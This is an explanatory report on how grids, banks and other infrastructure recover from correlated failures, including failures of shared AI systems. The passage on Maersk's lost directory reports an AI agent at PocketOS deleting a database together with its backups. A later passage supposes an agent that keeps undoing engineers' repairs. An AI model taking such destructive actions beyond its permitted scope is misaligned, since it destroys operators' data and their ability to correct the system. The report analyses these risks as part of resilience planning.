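| by 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
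| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants get going |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain begins to help Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete again |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | Spain meets 99.95% of demand |

France eventually supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW. Linnert and colleagues found that Spain's gas-fired plants also raised their output from about 5,000 MW before the blackout to about 12,000 MW. The four nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely and took no part in the restart. Diesel generators kept their cooling systems going.

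Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so at first it had no working neighbour. According to SEP, the Polish electrical engineers' association, the Portuguese operator asked its two black-start plants to start at 12:35 and 12:43, within ten minutes of the collapse. The first of them didn't run successfully until 16:11. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports failed starts and islands that operators had to rebuild. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) adds that some lines kept disconnecting.

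Spain's restart also had setbacks. According to Ortiz Noval, the electrical island in the south collapsed and operators had to start it again from zero. Staff had to visit some substations because remote communication had failed. About 840 people at Endesa's distribution company carried out around 25,500 operations during the restart. Half of the company's customers had power by about 10 p.m., and 99% had it by 11 a.m. the next day. Red Eléctrica reports 99.95% by 7 a.m., but that figure is for demand across mainland Spain, while Endesa's is for customers in its own area, which includes the south, where the restart had fallen behind.

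The grid was working again within 16 hours, but at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died because of the blackout. Three were members of one family who apparently died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator at home, and another was a woman whose home ventilator ran out of battery. A Spanish employers' organisation estimated the economic losses at €1.6 billion.

### Texas: when the plants for a restart fail too

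Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021. Extreme cold froze equipment at power stations and reduced the supply of gas, while people used more electricity for heating. Early on 15 February the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have begun to disconnect more power stations, which would probably have brought down the whole Texas grid. Operators prevented this by cutting power to customers, which reduced demand by up to 20,000 MW at the worst point.

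Those cuts lasted almost three days, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm and the cold. A total collapse could have been much worse, because Texas would have depended mainly on its own black-start plants to restart the grid. Its connections to neighbouring grids can carry only about 1,200 MW in total.

A joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids, found that the cold had affected black-start units as well as ordinary ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that nine of the 13 main black-start generators had problems at some point during the storm. Some of the operators' power cuts also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, unintentionally reducing the stations' fuel supply.

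The cold therefore caused the shortage and could also have made the restart fail. If black-start plants use the same control software as ordinary plants, a bad update could likewise stop both, and having 13 black-start plants would then add little protection. Applying this to AI is conjecture, but any shared software could have the same effect.

### AI in the control room

The best-established use of AI in grid operation is forecasting. Operators and electricity traders use machine learning to predict demand, wind and sunshine. Other uses are mostly trials or advice to human operators. In 2025 California's grid operator began testing a system that uses a language model to read reports about equipment outages. The French operator RTE has run competitions since 2019 in which entrants train programs to manage a simulated grid. No national grid operator is publicly known to let an AI system switch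 major lines without a person's approval.

A forecasting error affecting several countries at once is the easiest AI failure to imagine. Suppose five countries, each with a demand of 25,000 MW, use a model that underestimates demand by 3%. Together they would be 3,750 MW short, which is more than the automatic reserve of about 3,000 MW for all of continental Europe. But operators would normally see the gap growing over an hour or more, so they could start other power stations or, if there weren't enough, cut off some districts in a planned way, as the operator did in the invented holiday case. A collapse is therefore much less likely than it would seem from comparing the shortfall with the reserve.

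Better forecasts would not have prevented the Iberian blackout. Linnert and colleagues found that solar output closely matched the forecasts until the collapse. According to Power Peak Digest, the grid had also passed the usual planning checks, which test whether it can survive the loss of any single line or power station. Those checks didn't cover the voltage at each plant's relays or the order in which plants would disconnect.

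Faster control could have helped. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have acted in time, and this equipment already exists and follows fairly simple rules. They also developed a warning tool that calculates which plants would disconnect after a first failure. In simulations, including one of a large grid with the same kind of cascade, the tool flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the period it examined. Nobody has yet reported using it in a control room. The tool uses equations for the grid rather than a trained AI model, so its results support more automation but not necessarily AI.

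A more serious risk could come from letting the same AI tool choose settings for many plants. Germany had a similar problem with solar panels, without any AI. Its rules had required panels to disconnect if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, which was sensible when there were few of them. By about 2011, thousands of megawatts could have disconnected at the same moment, and engineers had to adjust hundreds of thousands of installations. An AI tool that recommended the same wrong setting to every plant could quickly recreate this problem, and the fault might stay hidden until grid conditions became unusual.

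The difficulty of a restart would also depend on which systems had the faulty AI. In the first hours of a black start, operators decide how much demand to add by watching the islands, so they can manage without a forecasting tool. A fault in the power stations' controllers would be much worse. Each plant might start normally and then disconnect when the voltage reached an incorrectly set limit, and the island would collapse again. Operators would have to find the bad setting before trying again, or use plants with older controllers.

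### Data centres that disconnect together

AI also affects the grid through its demand for electricity, and the evidence for this is better. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, some 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own backup power. Demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 1,500 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear power station.

NERC's review traced the data centres' disconnection to a failed surge protector on a 230 kV line. The line's relays disconnected it and automatically tried to reconnect it several times. This caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres have equipment that switches them to backup power after three such drops within a minute. These protective systems, rather than the electricity company, disconnected the data centres, and they all reacted to the same voltage drops in the same way.

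The grid kept running, and its frequency rose only to about 60.05 Hz because the eastern North American grid is so large. Local voltage rose to about 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by removing equipment that was supporting the voltage. Staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

This was a correlated disconnection, but not an AI failure. The data centres served many kinds of customers, and the review didn't find that AI programs had caused or worsened the event. AI matters because it is leading companies to build more and larger data centres, often close together. If 1,500 MW of demand disconnected from a smaller grid, or from one where the voltage was already near its limit, the effects could be much worse. Texas's grid operator has estimated that its grid could lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once before the frequency rose to 60.4 Hz, which it regards as the safe limit.

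The voltage rose in both Virginia and Spain. In principle, a group of data centres could disconnect, raise the voltage and cause power stations to disconnect too, but nobody has observed this complete sequence. Data centres' settings are easier to correct than those of thousands of small solar panels, because a grid operator can require a few dozen large customers to change them. In September 2025 NERC sent an alert recommending that grid companies study how large loads behave during disturbances and set clearer requirements before connecting them.

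Training an AI model can disturb the grid even when no data centre disconnects. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned that these swings could match frequencies at which a grid naturally oscillates. They proposed smoothing the demand with software, batteries and changes to the chips. One of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout had a frequency of about 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, but there is no evidence that data centres contributed to it.

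A large data centre would be difficult to reconnect during a black start, because it can use several hundred megawatts and grid operators may want to add only 25 or 50 at a time. They could leave it until late in the restart, since large data centres usually have generators and enough fuel for a day or two. If the restart took longer than that and trucks couldn't deliver more diesel, cloud services would fail too.

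### If the equipment is damaged

All these recoveries depended on equipment that still worked. If a blackout destroyed large transformers, operators might not be able to restore normal service within days, or even months. These transformers change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order for a particular site. In 2024 a US government advisory council reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers.

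Losing a transformer doesn't always mean losing power for that long. Suppose a substation has three, each able to carry half of peak demand. If one fails, nobody needs to lose power. If two fail, the utility can supply only half of peak demand and may have to give districts power in turns. If all three fail, customers depend on other routes or on spare transformers from elsewhere. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The local utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout, although repairs took 27 days.

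A spare transformer is useful only if its voltage and other properties suit the site, and moving one can require special railway wagons and reinforced roads. A correlated failure could use up both the spares and the factories' capacity to make more. If 20 substations each needed a replacement and companies had five suitable spares, the companies would have to compete with other buyers for 15 new transformers.

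Software can damage electrical equipment. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid. But to destroy many transformers, an AI error would probably have to defeat their protection as well as stress them. A wrong forecast or a bad instruction to a power station would normally cause protective relays to disconnect the equipment before it was damaged. The danger would be greater if one AI tool could change both how the grid operates and the relay settings at many substations. There is no documented case of AI causing this kind of damage. The simplest protection is to keep those relays outside the tool's control.

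## What could stop a failed system from coming back?

A power grid with undamaged transformers can stay dark if crews can't communicate or log in to the controls. A good copy of a bank's payment software is little use if engineers can't install it or the records it needs are wrong. Problems like these have slowed recovery from several large outages. None of the cases below began with an AI system, but an AI failure could plausibly cause an outage similar to each of them.

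### When the repair tools fail too

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about seven hours. During routine maintenance, a command that should only have measured spare capacity cut every connection in Facebook's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. Facebook had a program to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*

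A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, were set to stop advertising their own addresses if they lost contact with the data centres. The rule helps when one site has a bad connection, because users' requests then go to another site. This time every site had lost contact, so all the servers became unreachable at once, although they still worked.

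Facebook (2021) explained that its engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely during the outage because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the buildings, which are hard to enter by design. Data Center Dynamics reports that employees couldn't get into their offices because the security login ran on Facebook's own systems. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, thought better daily protection against intruders was worth a slower recovery from a rare mistake. That tradeoff would be harder to accept for a payment system, where each hour of delay does more harm.

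Rogers, a large Canadian phone and internet company, had a similar problem on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, describes how staff deleted a filter from some routers during an upgrade. The filter had limited the routing information that reached the central routers. Without it, those routers ran out of memory and crashed within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

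Rogers' engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage. Their network for remote repairs ran over the same central routers that had failed, so at first they couldn't read the error logs and had to send people to the equipment. Staff phones also used the Rogers network, so the company had to send employees SIM cards from its competitors. The engineers had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to undo.

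The outage also cut electronic payments, because Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, depended on Rogers. Many customers couldn't call 9-1-1 either. A phone normally uses another company's network for emergency calls if its own network disappears completely. But Rogers' radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call.

An automated decision had made the mistake more likely. Rogers first rated its seven-phase upgrade as high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to low, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. An AI tool that learned from past changes could misjudge risk in the same way, because past successes are weak evidence that a different kind of change is safe.

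Xona Partners point out that telecom companies already use AI to configure networks and find faults. If an engineer's AI assistant runs in the cloud that has failed, she can't use it to fix the outage. An assistant that still works could be worse if it shares the fault that caused the outage. In the invented holiday error, suppose a bank's engineers ask an assistant built on the same updated model why the screening software is blocking wages. The assistant also treats that Tuesday as a public holiday, so it tells them that the blocks look correct. They might lose an hour before somebody checks the date. Texas's black-start plants were similarly vulnerable in 2021, because the cold that disabled other plants affected them too.

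Companies can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a grid operator directs its repair crews by mobile phone, and the phone masts have batteries that last four hours. If the repair takes six hours, the crews lose contact before they finish, and the phone company can't recharge the batteries until the power is back. The two companies then need help from outside the circle, such as a satellite phone or a diesel generator.

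### The last copy of Maersk's directory

Engineers at the Danish shipping company Maersk had to recover from an attack that destroyed data as well as access. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how Russian hackers hid malicious software in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that most Ukrainian businesses used to pay taxes. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and on 27 June 2017 the malicious software, also called NotPetya, spread from there through the company's global network. Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, said it infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes (*NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Computer Weekly, 2019).

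Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but it had lost the directory that lists its users and machines and controls who can use what. About 150 servers around the world, called domain controllers, held synchronized copies of the directory. If one failed, it could be restored from the others. This protected Maersk against separate failures, but NotPetya reached all the copies through the same network. The index of the backups was also on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), which reports a later talk by Adam Banks.

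One copy survived because a power cut in West Africa had disconnected it before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues say it was in Ghana, where the internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Adam Banks said it was in Lagos and that Maersk's corporate jet collected it. Either way, Maersk had not planned to keep an offline copy there. Banks estimated that the copy saved up to four weeks.

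Accounts of Maersk's recovery time range from two weeks to three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that the chief executive told investors no data was lost and business was back to normal after two weeks. Steinberg and colleagues write that rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. Adam Banks later said the business took three months to get fully back online. The shorter figures mostly measure the time until cargo moved normally again, and the longer ones the time until the company finished repairing its systems.

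An AI agent could cause a similar loss if it had permission to delete both a database and its backups, as the agent at PocketOS did in April 2026. A model that only answers questions couldn't do this by itself. Many companies would lose their data together only if their agents all had such permissions and made the same mistake before anyone stopped them. So this is less likely than an outage at a shared supplier, but it would be much harder to repair.

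### Records that are wrong

Maersk's staff could see that their systems were gone, but staff at a bank with wrong records may not know that any records are wrong, or which ones.

Suppose an AI agent adds 200,000 entries a day to a bank's ledger, and a fault makes 0.1% of them wrong, for instance by crediting the wrong customer. An auditor who checks 20 random entries a day has a 43% chance of finding no errors in six weeks. By then, 8,400 of the agent's 8.4 million entries are wrong.

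If the bank had lost those six weeks of entries, it would know where the gap was and could try to fill it from other banks' books. But here some of the entries are wrong, and restoring a backup from before the fault would remove almost 8.4 million correct entries along with the 8,400 errors. The bank may not have such a backup. If it keeps daily backups for 30 days, all of them contain wrong entries.

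Checking every entry by hand, at a minute each, would take 140,000 hours, or seven weeks for 500 people. A program that compares the entries with other records could do most of this work. If it caught 90% of the wrong entries and also flagged 1% of the right ones, staff would have about 91,000 entries to check, which would take 40 people about a week. But the program would miss 840 wrong entries, and staff wouldn't know which ones they were.

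Comparing records reveals errors only if the records are independent. Suppose a buyer's bank and a seller's bank both use the same model to read invoices, and the model misreads €1,450 as €14,500. Both banks record the wrong amount, so their books match. To find the error, somebody has to look at the original invoice or hear a complaint from the customer.

Correcting the ledger also doesn't undo the effects of the wrong balances. A customer whose balance was too low may have paid overdraft fees or missed a rent payment, and one whose balance was too high may have spent the extra money. Other programs may have used the wrong balances to calculate interest or refuse loans, so errors can keep spreading after the agent has stopped.

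The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test used a scenario in which an attacker, helped by an insider, changed payees' details at two firms at the same time. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, conclude that clean data is important both for restoring the service and for sending payments accurately through another system. They add that some firms might be unable to restore their services until a third party, such as a payment system operator, had recovered.

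The Bank's standard is that the financial system should be able to make payments on the day they are due. The exercise supported its view that trying to meet this deadline can do more harm than missing it, and the Bank changed the standard to allow for such cases. If a bank restarts on time with wrong payee details, it sends more money to the wrong people, some of whom will be hard to trace. This was a desktop exercise, so it doesn't show how long cleaning real data would take.

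There is some direct evidence that language models can damage records without anyone noticing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work, including an accounting ledger. In one task, the model split the ledger into a file for each type of expense and then, in a new session, merged the files back into one in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original ledger.

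Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and Laban and colleagues scored how much of the original content survived. The three best models lost about a quarter of it on average, mostly through a small number of serious errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Giving four models tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by a further 6 points on average, perhaps partly because the tools were basic.

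A bank's ledger should fare much better than this. Newer models have come out since the test, and a bank wouldn't normally let a language model rewrite its whole ledger as text. Its database would also reject some errors, for example by requiring debits to equal credits. That rule would catch a missing line, but not a payment to the wrong customer.

The test's results over time seem more relevant to banks than the average loss. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%. A bank that tested an agent on a few short tasks could therefore badly underestimate the damage it might do over several weeks.

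### Can people still do the work by hand?

Maersk kept most of its business going without its computers. Its chairman said that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the other 80% manually, according to Ti Insight. Employees kept paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail. Maersk's Adam Banks said in a 2019 conference talk, reported by Computer Weekly, that port authorities let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. These accounts come from Maersk's own managers, but they suggest that people can replace a lot of software if customers and officials cooperate.

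A bank couldn't do the same with ordinary payments, because there are too many. If a clerk can process 20 payments an hour, the largest bank in the holiday example would need 50,000 clerks to handle its million payments an hour. With 500 clerks, it could process only 1% of them and would have to put the most urgent first, such as wages and payments to hospitals.

The clerks would also need to know how to do the work. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people without that knowledge. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator only watches it and takes over when something goes wrong, so the operator's skills fade from lack of practice. The situation is also likely to be unusual when the operator takes over, so it calls for more skill than the routine work did.

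Bainbridge added that operators need to know what a process is doing before they can control it. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators who take over after an automatic system fails may not have that time. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automatic system have usually done the work by hand, while their successors may never have. If she is right, the same AI failure could be harder to recover from after ten years of reliable service than after one.

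Several studies have measured parts of this effect. In one, from 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots' ability to control the plane by hand had mostly held up, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automatic systems usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Engineers could have similar trouble after an outage, because they need to work out what has failed more than they need manual skill.

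A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

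AI can also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Some participants with AI help still did well, particularly those who asked the AI for explanations instead of just copying its code.

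None of these studies covered bank staff or grid operators, and nobody seems to have measured how well either group could work without AI after months of relying on it. The results from pilots, doctors and programmers are consistent enough to take seriously, but how much skill people lose probably varies a lot with the job. Requiring people to approve an AI system's recommendations may not preserve their skills, since approving a correct answer is easier than producing one.

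### Too few technicians

After some failures, a technician has to visit every machine, as many companies found after the CrowdStrike update. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 broken machines that each need half an hour of work, or 50,000 hours in total. With 500 technicians working ten hours a day, the repairs take 10 days. If five such organisations fail together and share those 500 technicians, the repairs take 50 days.

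How the technicians schedule the repairs matters too. If they repair the five organisations one at a time, the first is back after 10 days and the last after 50, with an average wait of 30 days. If they divide their time equally, all five are back on day 50. Repairing them in turn is clearly better, but someone has to decide the order.

Maersk had a lot of outside help in recovering from the NotPetya attack. Adam Banks, its head of technology, said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and that he borrowed cloud engineers from companies that had escaped the attack. Steinberg and colleagues count up to 600 people at a time at the recovery centre in Britain, so most of the 10,000 presumably worked elsewhere or for short periods. NotPetya hit other large companies on the same day, including FedEx and the drugmaker Merck, and when Banks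 phoned the head of Microsoft, he learned that he wasn't the first to call. A larger correlated failure might leave few unaffected companies to lend engineers.

Equipment can run short as well as people. Maersk planned to distribute clean software on USB sticks, but the shops didn't have enough, so its partners had to send the software over their own networks to their local offices and copy it onto sticks there.

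Maersk's best answer to the shortage of technicians was to train sales and support staff to set up PCs. In the example with five organisations, each has the equivalent of 100 technicians. If each also trains 1,000 of its own employees, who work half as fast as a technician, it has the equivalent of 600 and finishes in a little over eight days. This works only if the repair is simple enough to do from written instructions.

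Recovering from a faulty AI model in a supplier's data centre wouldn't take thousands of technicians, but there would be a shortage of people who could work out why the model had failed or judge whether a payment it had blocked was really fraud. Other companies would be looking for the same specialists, and a salesperson couldn't learn that work from a page of instructions.

AI could also relieve the shortage. A company can run a thousand copies of a working AI agent much more easily than it can hire a thousand technicians, and the agents could search logs or compare ledgers around the clock. But the company would need a model without the original fault and enough computing capacity to run it. Managers would also have to give the agents access to systems that another AI had damaged, perhaps only days earlier.

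### When the cause is still active

The repair times above assume that whatever caused the damage has stopped. At Maersk, staff first had to disconnect the whole company network so that NotPetya couldn't spread further. This took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight according to Adam Banks. Staff then rebuilt the infected computers from a clean copy rather than wait for antivirus companies to find a way to remove NotPetya. Banks thinks this saved eight to ten days.

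A malfunctioning AI agent could undo repairs without any hostile intent. Suppose it has been instructed to keep a setting at a certain value, and that value is wrong. Each time an engineer corrects the setting, the agent changes it back. The engineer has to withdraw the agent's permissions before repairing anything, and also find any other agents with the same instruction. If nobody has kept a list of what each agent can change, this search could take longer than the repair.

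Engineers may not know at first whether a mistake or an attack caused a failure. About an hour after Rogers' network failed, its technology chief warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks, although his own company's upgrade had caused the outage. Until the cause is known, other companies have good reason to keep their systems disconnected from the one that failed. A bank that made a mistake can show them which change it reversed, but a bank that was attacked would have to convince them that the intruder no longer had access. Its software could be working for days before other banks accepted its payments.

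## Which preparations make recovery more likely, and have they been tested?

Banks and utilities can prepare for a shared AI failure by making it less likely, limiting its spread and speeding up repairs. They have often practised recovering from cyberattacks and supplier outages, but no published exercise appears to have tested a fault shared by AI systems at many firms. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of failure.

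### Catching a bad update early

Releasing updates in stages is probably the cheapest protection against many systems failing from a common cause. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of customers first and stopped when their machines crashed, about 85,000 computers would have needed repair. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such files.

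Releasing an update in stages only catches faults that show up quickly. In the invented holiday case, the model is wrong about one Tuesday. If the supplier had staged the release over the previous two weeks, it would have seen nothing unusual, and all ten banks would still have had the bad model on the day. A bank could protect itself by leaving 5% of its payments on the old model for a month after each update. At a million payments an hour, the old model would handle more than 800 a minute, so staff could see almost at once that the new one was blocking a far larger share. The bank would have to pay for both models, and the supplier would have to keep the old one running.

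Delay is harder to justify for security patches, because the flaw stays open in the meantime. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of breaking into a bank through a certain flaw, and the patch has a 0.5% chance of stopping the bank's payments. Waiting five days adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a break-in. If other users discover four fifths of bad patches in that time, waiting also cuts the risk of an outage by 0.4 points. If both events would do the bank equal harm, waiting is slightly worse than patching immediately, though it would be slightly better if the daily risk of a break-in were half as large.

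Nobody has published good estimates of these risks. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported at the end of August 2026 that companies were issuing more patches but that widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws had not yet appeared, which favours taking a little time to test patches. But *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), shows that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers has shrunk markedly in recent years, which favours installing patches sooner.

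If every bank waits for the others to install a patch first, nobody finds out whether it is faulty. A supplier could avoid this by dividing its customers into groups and deciding the order in which the groups get the patch, ideally so that no group contains most of a country's payment capacity.

### Paying for a second supplier

Suppose a tested backup model with reserved capacity would cost a bank $1.5 million a year and spare it 400 hours of disruption a year. If each hour of disruption costs the bank $10,000, the backup saves $4 million and is worth having. If each hour costs $2,000, it saves only $800,000, and the bank is better off without it.

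But this calculation leaves out the costs to everyone else, such as a shop that doesn't get paid. The backup could therefore be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the bank. Adrian and colleagues argue that firms' incentives in cybersecurity in general may also differ from what would be best for society, and they conclude that governments need to intervene.

A law requiring every bank to have two AI suppliers could cost the banks a lot of money and add little diversity. There are so few suppliers that all ten banks might choose the same two, and the same cloud provider.

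### Limits on what an agent can do

In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 recommended practices for using AI. The final version recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The June draft gave the example of transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

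An agent needs a limit on its total payments as well as on each transaction. Suppose it needs approval for any payment above $10,000, and a fault makes it send 50,000 wrong payments of $200 each. All $10 million could go out without approval. A limit of $500,000 an hour on the agent's total payments would stop it after 2,500 of them. If ten banks had the same fault and the same hourly limit, they would lose at most $5 million in total in the first hour, instead of up to $100 million. The hourly limit would also stop legitimate payments on a busy payday unless somebody raised it in time.

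Human approval has a similar weakness, because reviewers can check only a limited number of requests. If a reviewer needs a minute for each request and a fault produces 5,000 requests an hour, the bank needs 84 reviewers. With fewer, either a queue builds up or the reviewers start approving requests without reading them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clear risk that people will eventually rubber-stamp what an AI system suggests.

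Good records could shorten a recovery, because engineers have to find all the faulty agents before they can stop them from undoing repairs. In its June draft, the FSB describes banks that record which tools each agent can use and what it may do with them, though some banks with less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets. In its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB notes that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, so the records need frequent checking.

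The draft also recommends version control, so that a bank can return to an earlier configuration. A bank that rents its model may not be able to do this if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. For such cases, the FSB suggests contracts that require suppliers to provide timely information, along with other safeguards. That information would help the bank understand the failure, but the bank would still need a replacement for the failed model.

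Banks can also divide their networks so that a fault or an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. Adrian and colleagues recommend this, but warn that such controls can be costly and difficult to put in place. They cite a CrowdStrike estimate that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to others. Staff who have to investigate an alarm before cutting a connection may act too late, so it is safer to block connections between the parts by default. These barriers can also slow repairs. During Facebook's 2021 outage, the company's own security measures kept its engineers out.

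### Clean copies, cash and credit

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at many firms at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", according to The Record. He also asked governments to support the safe release of advanced AI models (FSB press release, 2026).

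To rebuild from bare metal, staff start with blank machines and install the operating system, the user directory, the applications and finally the data, without using anything from the damaged system. Copying the data alone can take days. A bank with 400 terabytes of data and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection needs about 89 hours to copy it all back. To finish in two hours, it would need about 45 such connections or a second copy already loaded and ready to use.

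Many American banks take part in a scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Every night they save their customers' account data in a standard format and store it in a vault cut off from their other systems. If a bank couldn't restore its own systems, it could use the copy to show customers their balances on another platform. The industry set this up after a series of exercises with the government in 2014 and 2015, so exercises sometimes lead to changes. But a nightly copy can miss up to a day of payments, and it preserves an AI agent's wrong entries along with the correct ones.

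For household shopping, a simpler substitute is a card that works without a connection to the bank. The chip and the shop's terminal check the card and a spending limit, and the terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. No fraud model at the bank has to approve the payment first. The main risk is that the customer's account is empty. If a million people each spend €50 a day this way for three days, and 2% of the money never arrives, the loss is €3 million. That seems a reasonable price for letting a million people buy food. Sweden's central bank and the payments industry set July 2026 as the deadline for making offline card payments possible for essential goods, such as food, medicine and fuel.

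Terminals and tills still need electricity. During the Spanish blackout of April 2025, many shops could only take cash. Economists at the European Central Bank later noted that authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 in cash per person, enough for about three days. Neither cash nor offline cards would help much with wages or large payments between companies.

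Pre-arranged lending is better tested, because central banks also lend to banks in normal times. By 2024, American banks had placed about $1 trillion more collateral with the Federal Reserve than before Silicon Valley Bank failed, which would let them borrow faster. But the outage could also affect a central bank's own systems, and Adrian and colleagues say its continuity plans should cover lending during a cyber incident. Public funding for large banks that have already failed is less ready. A recent peer review listed in the FSB's *Reports to the G20* found that it needed more work before authorities could rely on it.

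According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns*, the Bank's July 2026 report on financial stability covers the case in which only the AI fails, and asks firms to make sure that critical services can continue when a supplier's AI system is unavailable. A bank could test this by switching off its fraud model for an hour on a quiet Sunday and using simple rules instead. It would learn more if it sometimes made the model give wrong answers in a test system, since staff may take much longer to notice wrong answers than an outage.

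### What the rules require

The best-known recovery target is two hours. Two groups of central banks and securities regulators (CPMI and IOSCO) published it in 2012, in international principles for market infrastructures such as payment systems and clearing houses. Under these principles, an operator should plan to have critical systems working again within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of that day. Guidance from 2016 adds that operators should use their judgement, so that restarting doesn't make things worse.

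Operators may still miss such a target. In 2022 CPMI and IOSCO reported that a small number of the operators they surveyed did not fully meet expectations for planning a two-hour recovery from a cyberattack, and called this a serious concern. In February 2025 a hardware fault stopped the ECB's TARGET services, which settle large payments and securities trades, for most of a working day. Diagnosing an AI model that gives plausible wrong answers could easily take longer.

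DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, requires financial firms to test their critical systems, keep backup systems separate from the originals, and plan how they would leave an important supplier. The largest firms also have to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. It doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can use those companies' models through clouds that are on the list.

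European supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, recommend changes, and fine it for refusing to cooperate. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. That threat might persuade a supplier to prepare better, but supervisors would not want to carry it out during an outage.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. Its rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies. It is unclear whether it has done so since. Until a cloud company is designated, regulators can ask a bank about its dependence on that company but can't use the new powers on the company itself.

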